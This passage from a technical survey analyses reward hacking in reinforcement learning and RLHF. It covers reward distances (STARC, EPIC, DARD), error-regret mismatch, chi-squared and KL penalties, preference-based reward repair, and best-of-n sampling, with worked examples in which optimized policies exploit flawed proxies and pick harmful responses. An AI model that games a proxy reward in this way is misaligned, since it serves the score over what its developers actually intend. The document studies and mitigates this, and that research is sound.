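| Values giving up at 4.6 and the shortcut at −100 | Detour, give up, shortcut | 1.71 | Almost 100% |
| Negative of the true reward | Give up, shortcut, detour | 2 | 100% |

The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way, but its size depends on more than order. The proxies that assign 5 and 13 to a slip rank the three options identically, and both wrongly place the shortcut above the detour. The proxy that assigns 13 overvalues the shortcut more, which matters once policies can mix the options. Under that proxy, taking the shortcut 70% of the time and otherwise giving up has a value of 4.74, slightly more than the detour's 4.7, but its true value is only 3.48. Under the proxy that assigns 5, the mixture has a value of 3.62, which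 correctly places it below the detour.

The fourth proxy is the earlier example that preserves only the best policy. Its distance is large because it badly misranks the other two.

### Bounds in both directions

A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all pairs of rewards and all moves that do not lower the proxy value,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

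It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards, at least one of these moves has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

A distance between rewards is sound if a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and complete if a small worst-case regret guarantees a small distance. Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two rewards that each give all policies the same value. In the table, the regret is between 0.5 and about 1.1 times the distance wherever the distance is not zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete in every environment with finitely many states and actions. The constants that bound the ratio of regret to distance depend on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the rewards.

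The proof of soundness starts with two standardized rewards that differ by at most δ on every transition. Any policy's values under the two rewards then differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of δ over an endless run. Changing policy without lowering the proxy value can therefore lower the true value by at most twice this amount. Finally, we undo the normalization by multiplying by the size of the standardized true reward. That size is at most a constant times the gap between the best and worst true values.

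To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues use the geometry of visit counts. If two non-trivial rewards are a positive distance apart, there is an angle between them once we discard the directions in which visit counts cannot change. The set of possible visit counts contains a small ball. We can pick two opposite points on its surface that have equal proxy values but whose true values differ by an amount that grows with the angle. Moving from the better point to the worse one leaves the proxy value unchanged and loses at least as much true value as completeness requires.

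Any two distances that are both sound and complete must agree up to constant factors. Suppose the first is complete with constant L₁ and the second is sound with constant U₂. The worst-case regret is then at least L₁d₁ and at most U₂d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂. Swapping their roles gives a bound in the other direction.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that we should not expect to improve substantially on STARC distances. This is true of the form of the guarantee, but constant factors can matter a lot in practice. Two sound and complete distances can differ on which of two proxies is closer to the true reward. And if U is 50, a distance of 0.02 guarantees nothing, because the bound, U times the distance, already covers the full range of possible loss.

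### EPIC and robustness to new environments

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had earlier proposed the equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), which does not use transition probabilities at all. To remove shaping, EPIC replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and another state, drawn independently from fixed distributions. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exact opposites.

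The advantage is that a small EPIC distance limits the loss even in environments that developers have not tested. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret of at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the L2 length of the true reward. K is large if the proxy's or the true reward's optimal policy often makes transitions that are rare in the chosen distribution. In one of their examples, two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to. One of the rewards has a heavy penalty for falling off a cliff, so the best route changes once the agent can slip. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, whereas a developer who trained a policy on each and compared the results without slipping would find no difference.

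The EPIC distance still depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze task that matched the true reward except near a remote "mirage" state, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random behavior and nearly zero on those from an expert, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two that reached more of the maze. Policies trained on the mirage reward had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

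EPIC is not sound because it does not remove redistribution. Suppose we start with the true reward in the travel example and its negative, then add 1,000 to both for a successful shortcut and subtract 4,000 from both for a slip. Slips happen 20% of the time, so these changes average to zero. The first reward now pays 1,004 for success and −3,996 for a slip, while the second pays 996 and −4,004. The two rewards look almost identical and their EPIC distance is close to zero, but they still rank all policies in opposite orders. The bound proved by Gleave and colleagues still holds because ‖R‖ is now enormous, but it is too loose to be useful when the gap between the best and worst policies is only 3.7.

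EPIC isn't complete either. The two rewards described earlier that swap 1 and 0.5 rank policies the same way under all transition probabilities, but their EPIC distance is positive. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If actions have no effect on the reward, for instance, all policies are worth the same, so regret is zero however different the rewards are.

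### DARD and impossible transitions

Because EPIC pairs states at random, it needs rewards for transitions that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward model is not trained on such transitions, so its scores for them may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), which instead draws next states from a model of the environment.

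Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. They fitted one reward model directly to reward values and another to comparisons. Policies trained on the first model had an average return of 82.3, and those trained on the second had 32.8. On transitions from random behavior, EPIC wrongly placed the second model closer to the true reward (0.165, versus 0.182 for the first), while DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 for the second, versus 0.050 for the first). Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works poorly where all nearby transitions have similar rewards, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

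DARD has no proven regret bound. Its formula can still include a few impossible transitions, and Skalse and colleagues use this to construct two rewards that order policies identically but have a positive DARD distance.

| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes scaling and shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes redistribution | No | No | Yes |
| Depends on transition probabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
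| Upper bound on regret | Relative to the length of the reward vector | None proved | Relative to the range of true values |
| Lower bound on worst-case regret | No | Not in general | Yes |

STARC depends on transition probabilities, which is a weakness if the environment may change, because redistribution is harmless only under the original probabilities. Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance with the probabilities of the environment where the policy will be used, but developers may not know these in advance.

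### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they calculated the regret from optimizing one reward instead of the other, along with several distances between the two rewards. They then measured how well each distance correlated with regret across the pairs. When they used the L2 norm both to normalize the rewards and to measure the distance between them, the correlations were 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL.

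The choice of norm mattered too. Replacing L2 with L1, which sums absolute differences, raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The correlation for EPIC's way of removing shaping fell to 0.052 with one unusual combination of norms. VAL did better than EPIC's method in 40 of 42 combinations.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, whereas the theorems cover all pairs of policies. The environments were also small enough for the distances to be calculated exactly, which is impossible for most realistic tasks.

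Sampling can introduce large errors. In a second test, Skalse and colleagues used the same kind of simulated robot arm and estimated each reward's STARC distance from the true reward:

| Reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a smaller reward for a second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

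The estimates are in the expected order, but the first distance should be exactly 0. Skalse and colleagues say the estimate is too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, which prevents noise from canceling out. The last estimate is too low, since that distance should be 2. Independent noise would explain both errors, because it makes any two rewards look closer to perpendicular, and perpendicular rewards are about 1.41 apart. The estimates can therefore help developers rank proxies, but they are too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

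### Why the true value can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues project the true reward and the proxy onto the directions in which visit counts can change, then measure the angle between them. This angle is equivalent to a STARC distance up to constant factors. The visit counts of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. Each reward defines a direction through this shape, and a policy's value depends on how far along that direction its visit counts lie.

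Suppose an optimizer starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest. At first it can move straight along the proxy, which also raises the true value if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When the optimizer reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy value, but if it is more than 90° from the true reward, the true value falls.

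We can see this with the proxy that gives a reward of 13 for a slip. To keep the geometry simple, we treat each of the three options as a single choice whose reward is its expected return, so the visit counts are three probabilities. The angle between the rewards is 19.6°.

| Stage | Detour | Shortcut | Give up | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.01 | 3.41 |
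| Reaches the edge | 41% | 59% | 0% | 5.67 | 4.61 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.34 | 4.54 |

At first, the optimizer mostly learns not to give up, which raises both the proxy value and the true value. Once the probability of giving up reaches zero, the optimizer can raise the proxy value only by replacing the detour with the shortcut, which lowers the true value.

The true value can keep rising after a boundary, since the new direction may still be within 90° of the true reward. But under steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next, so later segments point further away from the proxy, and this leaves more room for the true value to fall. This explains why overoptimization tends to appear late and why it is less likely when the angle between the rewards is small.

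### Stopping early and what it costs

The same geometry provides a stopping rule for developers who know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The step is certain not to lower the true value only if this sum is at most 90°, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop before the first step for which

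(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ · (length of the projected proxy).

In the example, the projected proxy has a length of 3.87, so with θ = 19.6° the threshold is 1.30. The gain per unit of distance is 3.87 on the way to the edge and 1.16 along it. Since 1.16 is below the threshold, the rule stops the optimizer at the edge, where the true value peaks. Under steepest ascent, this point also has the highest worst-case true value on the path, across all rewards of a given length within the angle θ.

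The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as *any* reward within the angle would decline. If the true reward in the example had matched the proxy, stopping at the edge would have given up 0.67 in true value, or 13% of the range.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true value in grids, grids with a cliff, random environments and trees. They drew two random rewards for each environment, used one as the true reward, and created ten proxies by moving gradually from one to the other. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength. The true value ended below its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on their mix of close and distant proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often overoptimization occurs in real training.

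Stopping early prevented the decline in every case, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in random environments to 44% in grids with a cliff. In random environments the median loss was about 0.1%, though some runs lost almost all of the true reward. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the stopping rule is most suitable when avoiding a decline is essential, since ordinary optimization can achieve more true reward.

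Developers could lose less by stopping early if they used the stopping point as a signal to learn more about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that pauses whenever the next step might do harm, obtains a better proxy and a smaller angle bound, and then continues. They prove that it reaches the best policy if the angle bound shrinks to zero.

All of this depends on θ being a valid upper bound on the angle. If the angle exceeds θ, the rule may stop too late or not at all, and the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments of the true reward, or from the learning method and the amount of training data. The rule also needs visit counts, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments and are noisy.

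## Agreement on sampled behaviour and what optimization does to it

Developers need the true reward for every state and action to calculate the distances in the previous section exactly, but they usually have only samples, such as responses from an existing policy and people's judgments of them. They can check that the proxy agrees with these judgments, but optimization then changes the policy, which may start to produce responses that were rare or absent in the samples.

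### Low average error with high regret

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt in one of three ways, and developers train a reward model on its responses.

| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, or 0.2% of the range of true rewards. The proxy correctly orders 99.6% of pairs of different responses drawn from the data. A test set of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no harmful response. But the policy that maximizes the proxy always gives the harmful response, so its regret is 100%.

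Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this combination of low error on the data and high regret after optimization an *error-regret mismatch*. They define a data distribution D as safe, for a permitted error ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model whose average absolute error on D is at most ε times the range of true rewards has only optimal policies with regret below L. They measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

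Trouble can also arise when a reward model is too simple to match the true reward everywhere, because the version that fits best on the reference policy's responses may not fit best on a later policy's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that RLHF may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data and training.

### How much accuracy is enough

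Fluri and colleagues prove that if D gives every state and action a positive probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. In Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, the sufficient condition is

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of policy values / range of rewards) · (smallest probability in D) · L.

The smallest probability matters because a model with an average error of ε can be wrong by as much as ε/D(s, a) about a single action. In the example, the factors for discounting and range equal 1, so guaranteeing a regret below 10% requires an average error below 0.001 × 0.1/√2, or about 0.007%. The proxy's error is almost 30 times that. The condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2, and in realistic tasks the smallest probability is tiny because there are so many states and actions.

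If developers fix ε in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and its actions make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then overrate those actions with almost no increase in its average error.

Fluri gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. The chatbot could give a harmful answer in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be very rare in the data. Collecting more data on one style reduces the share of the others. If ε is 1% and there are 100 bad policies that have no actions in common, at least one of them accounts for no more than 1% of the data whatever the developers collect, so no data distribution is safe.

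The exact boundary between safe and unsafe data is a set of linear inequalities. Suppose that in the example we only want to rule out the worst policy, which always gives the harmful response. A reward model can make this response look best by raising its score to 1, by raising it to 0.5 and lowering the good response to 0.5, or by lowering both other responses to 0. The data are safe if each of these errors costs more than ε:

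- D(harmful) > ε
- ½ D(harmful) + ½ D(good) > ε
- D(good) + ½ D(fair) > ε

In general the inequalities depend on the true reward, the transition probabilities and the list of bad policies, so developers can't compute them for realistic tasks.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how far such mismatches explain real failures like jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

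Coverage, meaning how well the data represent what a policy does, also gives a bound for each particular policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) combines the proxy's squared error on its training data with a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from those data. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a bound of this kind:

average error on the policy's responses ≤ √((1 + χ²) · mean squared error on the data).

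Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (π(y) − D(y))²/D(y) over all responses y. The mean squared error in the example is 0.004. For a policy that always gives the good response, 1 + χ² is 2 and the bound is 0.09. For a policy that always gives the harmful response, 1 + χ² is 1,000 and the bound is 2, which is exactly the proxy's error.

### What regularization changes

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy helps if the reward model is accurate enough. Fluri and colleagues prove that keeping the reward model's error below some positive ε guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, provided that the data cover every state and action and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalized true reward. But this ε can again be impractically small.

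With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(proxy(y)/λ). In the example, this policy produces the harmful response 98% of the time when λ = 0.1. When λ = 1, it does so only 0.3% of the time, and its true value rises from 0.75 to 0.81.

Now suppose the reference policy gives the harmful response once in a million times. At λ = 1, a proxy score of 19.2 is enough to make the trained policy give it 99% of the time, but the average error is only about 0.002%, a hundredth of what it was before. As the response becomes rarer, its weight in the average error falls in proportion to its probability, while the score needed to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically.

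Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for standard RLHF, with Bradley-Terry comparisons and a KL penalty. The reference policy's responses are unsafe training data if every prompt has a sufficiently bad response to which the policy gives a low enough probability. Fluri and colleagues expect language models to meet this condition because they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

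### Correlation under the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues also start from the observation that a proxy is usually reasonable for familiar behavior. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy is *hackable* if some policy that maximizes it has a lower true value than the reference policy. The proxy in the example has a correlation of 0.97 and is hackable.

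Learned rewards often meet the first condition. If the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is at least 1 − ε. In the example, ε is 6.3%, so the correlation is at least 0.94.

The correlation also gives a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward. We can derive it in four steps.

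1. Shift and rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Call them T (true) and P (proxy). The average of P · T under the reference policy is then r.
2. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is P − rT. Under the reference policy it has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².
3. Let μ and μ₀ be the visit counts of the new policy and the reference policy, rescaled to sum to 1. The new policy's average of P − rT is the sum of (μ − μ₀)(P − rT). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), where χ² is the sum of (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀.
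4. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

with each gain measured in standard deviations of its reward under the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy value during training. The higher the correlation, the smaller the penalty needs to be. The table applies the bound to three policies in the example.

| Policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
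|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always good | 0.98 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 98% good, 2% harmful | 1.06 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Always harmful | 4.94 | 999 | −3.02 | −2.99 |

The middle policy is close to the one with the highest guaranteed gain. It gives the harmful response 20 times as often as the reference policy, but its true value is higher because it no longer gives the fair response. The bound applies to the average true reward, so a developer who wants to keep a particular response rare needs a true reward that assigns it a very low value.

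The guarantee also covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some tasks the bound is never positive even though a better policy exists, so the method prevents a loss but doesn't guarantee an improvement. Developers also have to estimate r. If they estimate it from 1,000 responses that happen to include no harmful ones, the measured correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero.

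### Why the penalty covers visited states

RLHF normally penalizes changes in action probabilities, but over a long run, small changes in these probabilities can greatly change which states the agent visits. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and has a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a bad one, with a discount factor of 0.99. It spends about half of its discounted time in the bad state. If a new policy raises the chance to 2%, that share rises to about two thirds, although the KL divergence between the action probabilities in the good state is only 0.004. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount factor of 0.999, the share rises by almost the same amount, and the divergence is a tenth as large.

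Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They also observed the problem in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy stayed close to it in action probabilities, but the simulated patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

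The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives one response to each prompt, but they can differ once the model holds long conversations or uses tools.

The choice of χ² over KL divergence matters even for single responses. Making a one-in-a-million response almost certain produces a KL divergence of about 14 but a √χ² of about 1,000, so a proxy has to overrate a rare response far more to overcome a √χ² penalty.

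### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic and diabetes simulators, a pandemic simulator, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF. In the RLHF test, a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, and one with 70 million parameters was the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands, and higher scores are better in all five environments.

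| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to a worse policy than the reference. The χ² penalty on visits improved on the reference policy in every setting, although in the pandemic simulator the improvement was only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. In RLHF, the two penalties had similar medians, but KL was less reliable. When a language model compared the trained models' responses with the reference policy's, the win rates over the five runs ranged from 12% to 54% with KL and from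 52% to 54% with χ².

These results use the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, which developers can't identify without access to the true reward. The choice matters a lot. In the traffic simulator, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a median of −54.35, hardly better than no penalty.

### Two definitions of hacking

The definition of an unhackable pair rules out reversals between any two policies in a set. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the reference policy only with policies that maximize the proxy. Suppose the proxy in the first example gave the harmful response 0.9 instead of 2. The best policy under the proxy would always give the good response, so the proxy would not be hackable in their sense. But it would still rank the harmful response above the fair one, which is a reversal.

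Some proxies are hackable only under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Suppose an easy and a hard prompt are equally common, and the reference policy chooses between a better and a worse response to each with equal probability. The true rewards are 1 and 0.8 on the easy prompt and 0.4 and 0.2 on the hard one. A proxy that gives 1 to any response on the easy prompt and 0 to any response on the hard one has a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward. It gives all policies the same value, so it creates ties but doesn't reverse any rankings. The proxy is still hackable under their definition because one of the tied policies always picks the worse response and so has a lower true value than the reference policy.

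The correlation in this example comes entirely from differences between prompts, which no policy can affect. Conversely, a proxy that matches the true reward except that it is 10 lower on the easy prompt ranks all policies correctly, but its correlation with the true reward is negative.

### An increasing relabelling can reverse the correlation

Correlation is a statement about an interval scale: changing a reward to ax + b, with a > 0, leaves it the same, but other increasing relabellings can change it. Suppose that five responses are equally common:

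| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Proxy | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Relabelled proxy | 1 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.33 |

The rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so replacing 5 with 100 does not change it. The linear correlation becomes negative, so the relabelled proxy no longer counts as correlated. Maximizing either version leads to response 2, whose true reward of 2 is below the reference policy's average of 3. The definition therefore classifies only the original as a hackable correlated proxy, although both versions lead to the same policy.

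A rank correlation cannot replace r in the bound, because the derivation uses the average product of the two rewards. Developers who know only the order of the true rewards cannot calculate r.

### Repairing the proxy with feedback

If the reference policy is poor, staying close to it limits how good the trained policy can become. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the reference policy mainly as a source of comparisons. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), trains a policy on the proxy, collects human preferences between that policy's runs and the reference policy's, learns a correction to add to the proxy, and repeats.

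The correction can fix a wrongly ordered pair by raising the better run's score or lowering the worse one's. PBRR favors lowering the worse one, since many proxies fail by overrating bad behavior. It also discourages corrections to pairs that the proxy already orders correctly. Both preferences fade during training, so the method can still correct a proxy that fails in other ways.

The paper proves that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. There is then no reversal between these two policies, and the repaired proxy is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. The proof does not rule out reversals between other policies. It assumes that the preferences are error-free and reflect the regret of each run, that there are comparisons between all the runs the two policies can produce, and that the correction fits every comparison.

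In the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato environments, PBRR matched or beat every alternative by the end of training, including learning a reward from scratch and penalizing distance from the reference policy. This held even with a randomly initialized reference policy. The researchers simulated the human preferences from the true reward, so the tests don't show how well PBRR works with real human judgments. In the diabetes simulator, optimizing the repaired reward for longer than was done during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

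### Training against every reward with a given correlation

Another approach is to plan for the least favorable true reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds this caution into the reward model, so that developers can optimize it without regularization. Its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy and assumes that the model can represent the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. After rescaling, each such reward is rP plus √(1 − r²) times some other reward that is uncorrelated with P and has variance 1. In the worst case, this other reward is lowest where the new policy has moved for reasons that the proxy does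 not explain. This gives

worst-case true gain = r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The formula resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but its penalty leaves out the part of χ² that the proxy gain accounts for. For the policy that always gives the good response, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.90, while their bound guarantees 0.76. A policy that does something the reference policy never does can have an arbitrarily low worst-case reward.

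Both methods use a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues' original training procedure left this network inaccurate, so some policies still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the network longer reduced these visits and improved worst-case results, even under the earlier method.

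In the same five types of environment, the new method had better worst-case returns than the earlier one and competitive true rewards. The better worst-case returns are partly expected, because the method optimizes them. A more independent test in the traffic and pandemic simulators sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations. The new method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

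A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time, which rules out implausible worst cases. Its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on a feature that was missing from training. Liu and colleagues chose r by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return, which they could do without knowing the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes, and Liu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose r. If the actual correlation is lower than r, the guarantee may not cover the true reward.

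## How different optimizers use the scores

The bounds in the previous section apply to a policy regardless of the method that produced it. We can often say more if we know the method, because some methods use only the order of the scores and others also use their sizes. We can tell them apart by checking which transformations of the proxy leave the result unchanged. If every strictly increasing transformation does, a proxy with the same order as the true reward works just as well as the true reward.

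The worked examples reuse outcomes A, B and C, now as three responses to one prompt. Their true rewards are 10, 9 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 10, 1 and 0. The reference policy produces them with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, so its true value is 8.2.

### Best-of-n sampling uses only ranks

Best-of-n sampling returns the same response after any strictly increasing relabelling of the scores, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. With four draws in the example, it returns A 34.4% of the time and C 0.01% of the time. The average true reward is 9.34 whether it selects by the true reward or the proxy.

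*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in best-of-n sampling, no reward model can do better than one that ranks all responses to a prompt correctly. Such a model always picks the response with the highest true reward from the n sampled. The earlier problem with gambles doesn't arise, because best-of-n sampling compares individual responses instead of policies.

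Drawing more responses also can't do harm if the ranking is right. If the probability that a single draw is no better than a given response is F, the probability for the best of n draws is Fⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. A larger n therefore gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level, which is the dominance condition from the section on gambles.

If the ranking contains errors, the true value can fall as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that the true value then either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose that, from the lowest proxy scores to the highest, the first 50% of responses have a true reward of 0, the next 40% have 10, the next 9% have 0 and the top 1% have 20. The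 true value is 4.2 with one draw, 6.7 with four, 4.9 with 20 and 8.0 with 50, so it changes direction twice. It can change direction at most as often as the true reward does along the proxy's ranking, so the theorem holds for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction only once. A developer who tunes n by looking for a single peak should first check that condition.

### KL-regularized training uses differences

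Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/λ). For any two responses y and y′ with proxy scores P(y) and P(y′), this gives

[π(y)/π(y′)] / [π₀(y)/π₀(y′)] = exp((P(y) − P(y′))/λ).

The trained policy therefore depends on the differences between scores. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the policy, and multiplying all scores by a positive number has the same effect as dividing λ by that number. Any other increasing transformation of the scores changes the policy. With λ = 5, training on the true reward produces A 13% of the time, B 85% and C 2%, while training on the proxy produces A 41% of the time, B 54% and C 6% (rounded).

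The proxy still raises the true value in this case, from 8.2 to 8.91. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a proxy is rank-preserving, the best KL-regularized policy has a higher true value than the reference policy for every λ > 0. They assume that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and that at least two responses differ in true reward.

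The proof can use a covariance. Let T be the true reward and let W be a response's new probability divided by its reference probability, so W averages 1 under the reference policy. The true gain is then

E₀[T · W] − E₀[T] · E₀[W] = Cov₀(T, W),

where the subscript means that we average over the reference policy's responses. The ratio W rises with the proxy score, and the proxy score is higher whenever T is higher. T and W therefore never rank two responses in opposite orders, which makes the covariance positive.

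This guarantees no net loss, but not an efficient improvement. The policy trained on the proxy has a KL divergence of 0.32 from the reference policy. Training on the true reward, with a smaller λ chosen to give the same divergence, would reach a true value of 9.36 instead of 8.91. The proxy's scores are in the right order but have the wrong sizes, so much of the divergence comes from replacing B with A, which gains only 1 each time.

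In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use the same covariance to predict gains before training. They draw responses from the base model, score them, and calculate how much the reweighting would raise any second reward. For the reward that training optimizes, the gain is exactly λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the example, λ is 5 and the divergences are 0.325 and 0.237, so the proxy value rises by 5 × 0.562 = 2.81. In tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to the highest possible reward for its divergence, while two widely used training methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

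Best-of-n does so well because it is a form of exponential reweighting. If scores have no ties, best-of-n multiplies the probability density of a response at percentile u by n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is proportional to exp((n − 1) · log u). KL-regularized training produces the same reweighting when the score is log u and λ = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n therefore replaces each proxy score with the log of its percentile under the reference policy.

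Khalaf and colleagues also study *soft best-of-n*, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to an exponential of its score, so it uses the sizes of the scores. They also study *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of responses and keeps the best. It comes within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the ideal reweighting if proxy scores are uniformly distributed. Khalaf and colleagues say this assumption loses little generality because developers can convert scores to percentiles. This conversion is an increasing relabelling, so it does not affect best-of-n, but it changes what KL-regularized training would produce.

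### Learning the order without the sizes

Developers who need only the order can learn it under weaker assumptions. Nishimori and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, and annotators who prefer the better response more than half the time. They prove that a large class of training losses then leads to a rank-preserving reward.

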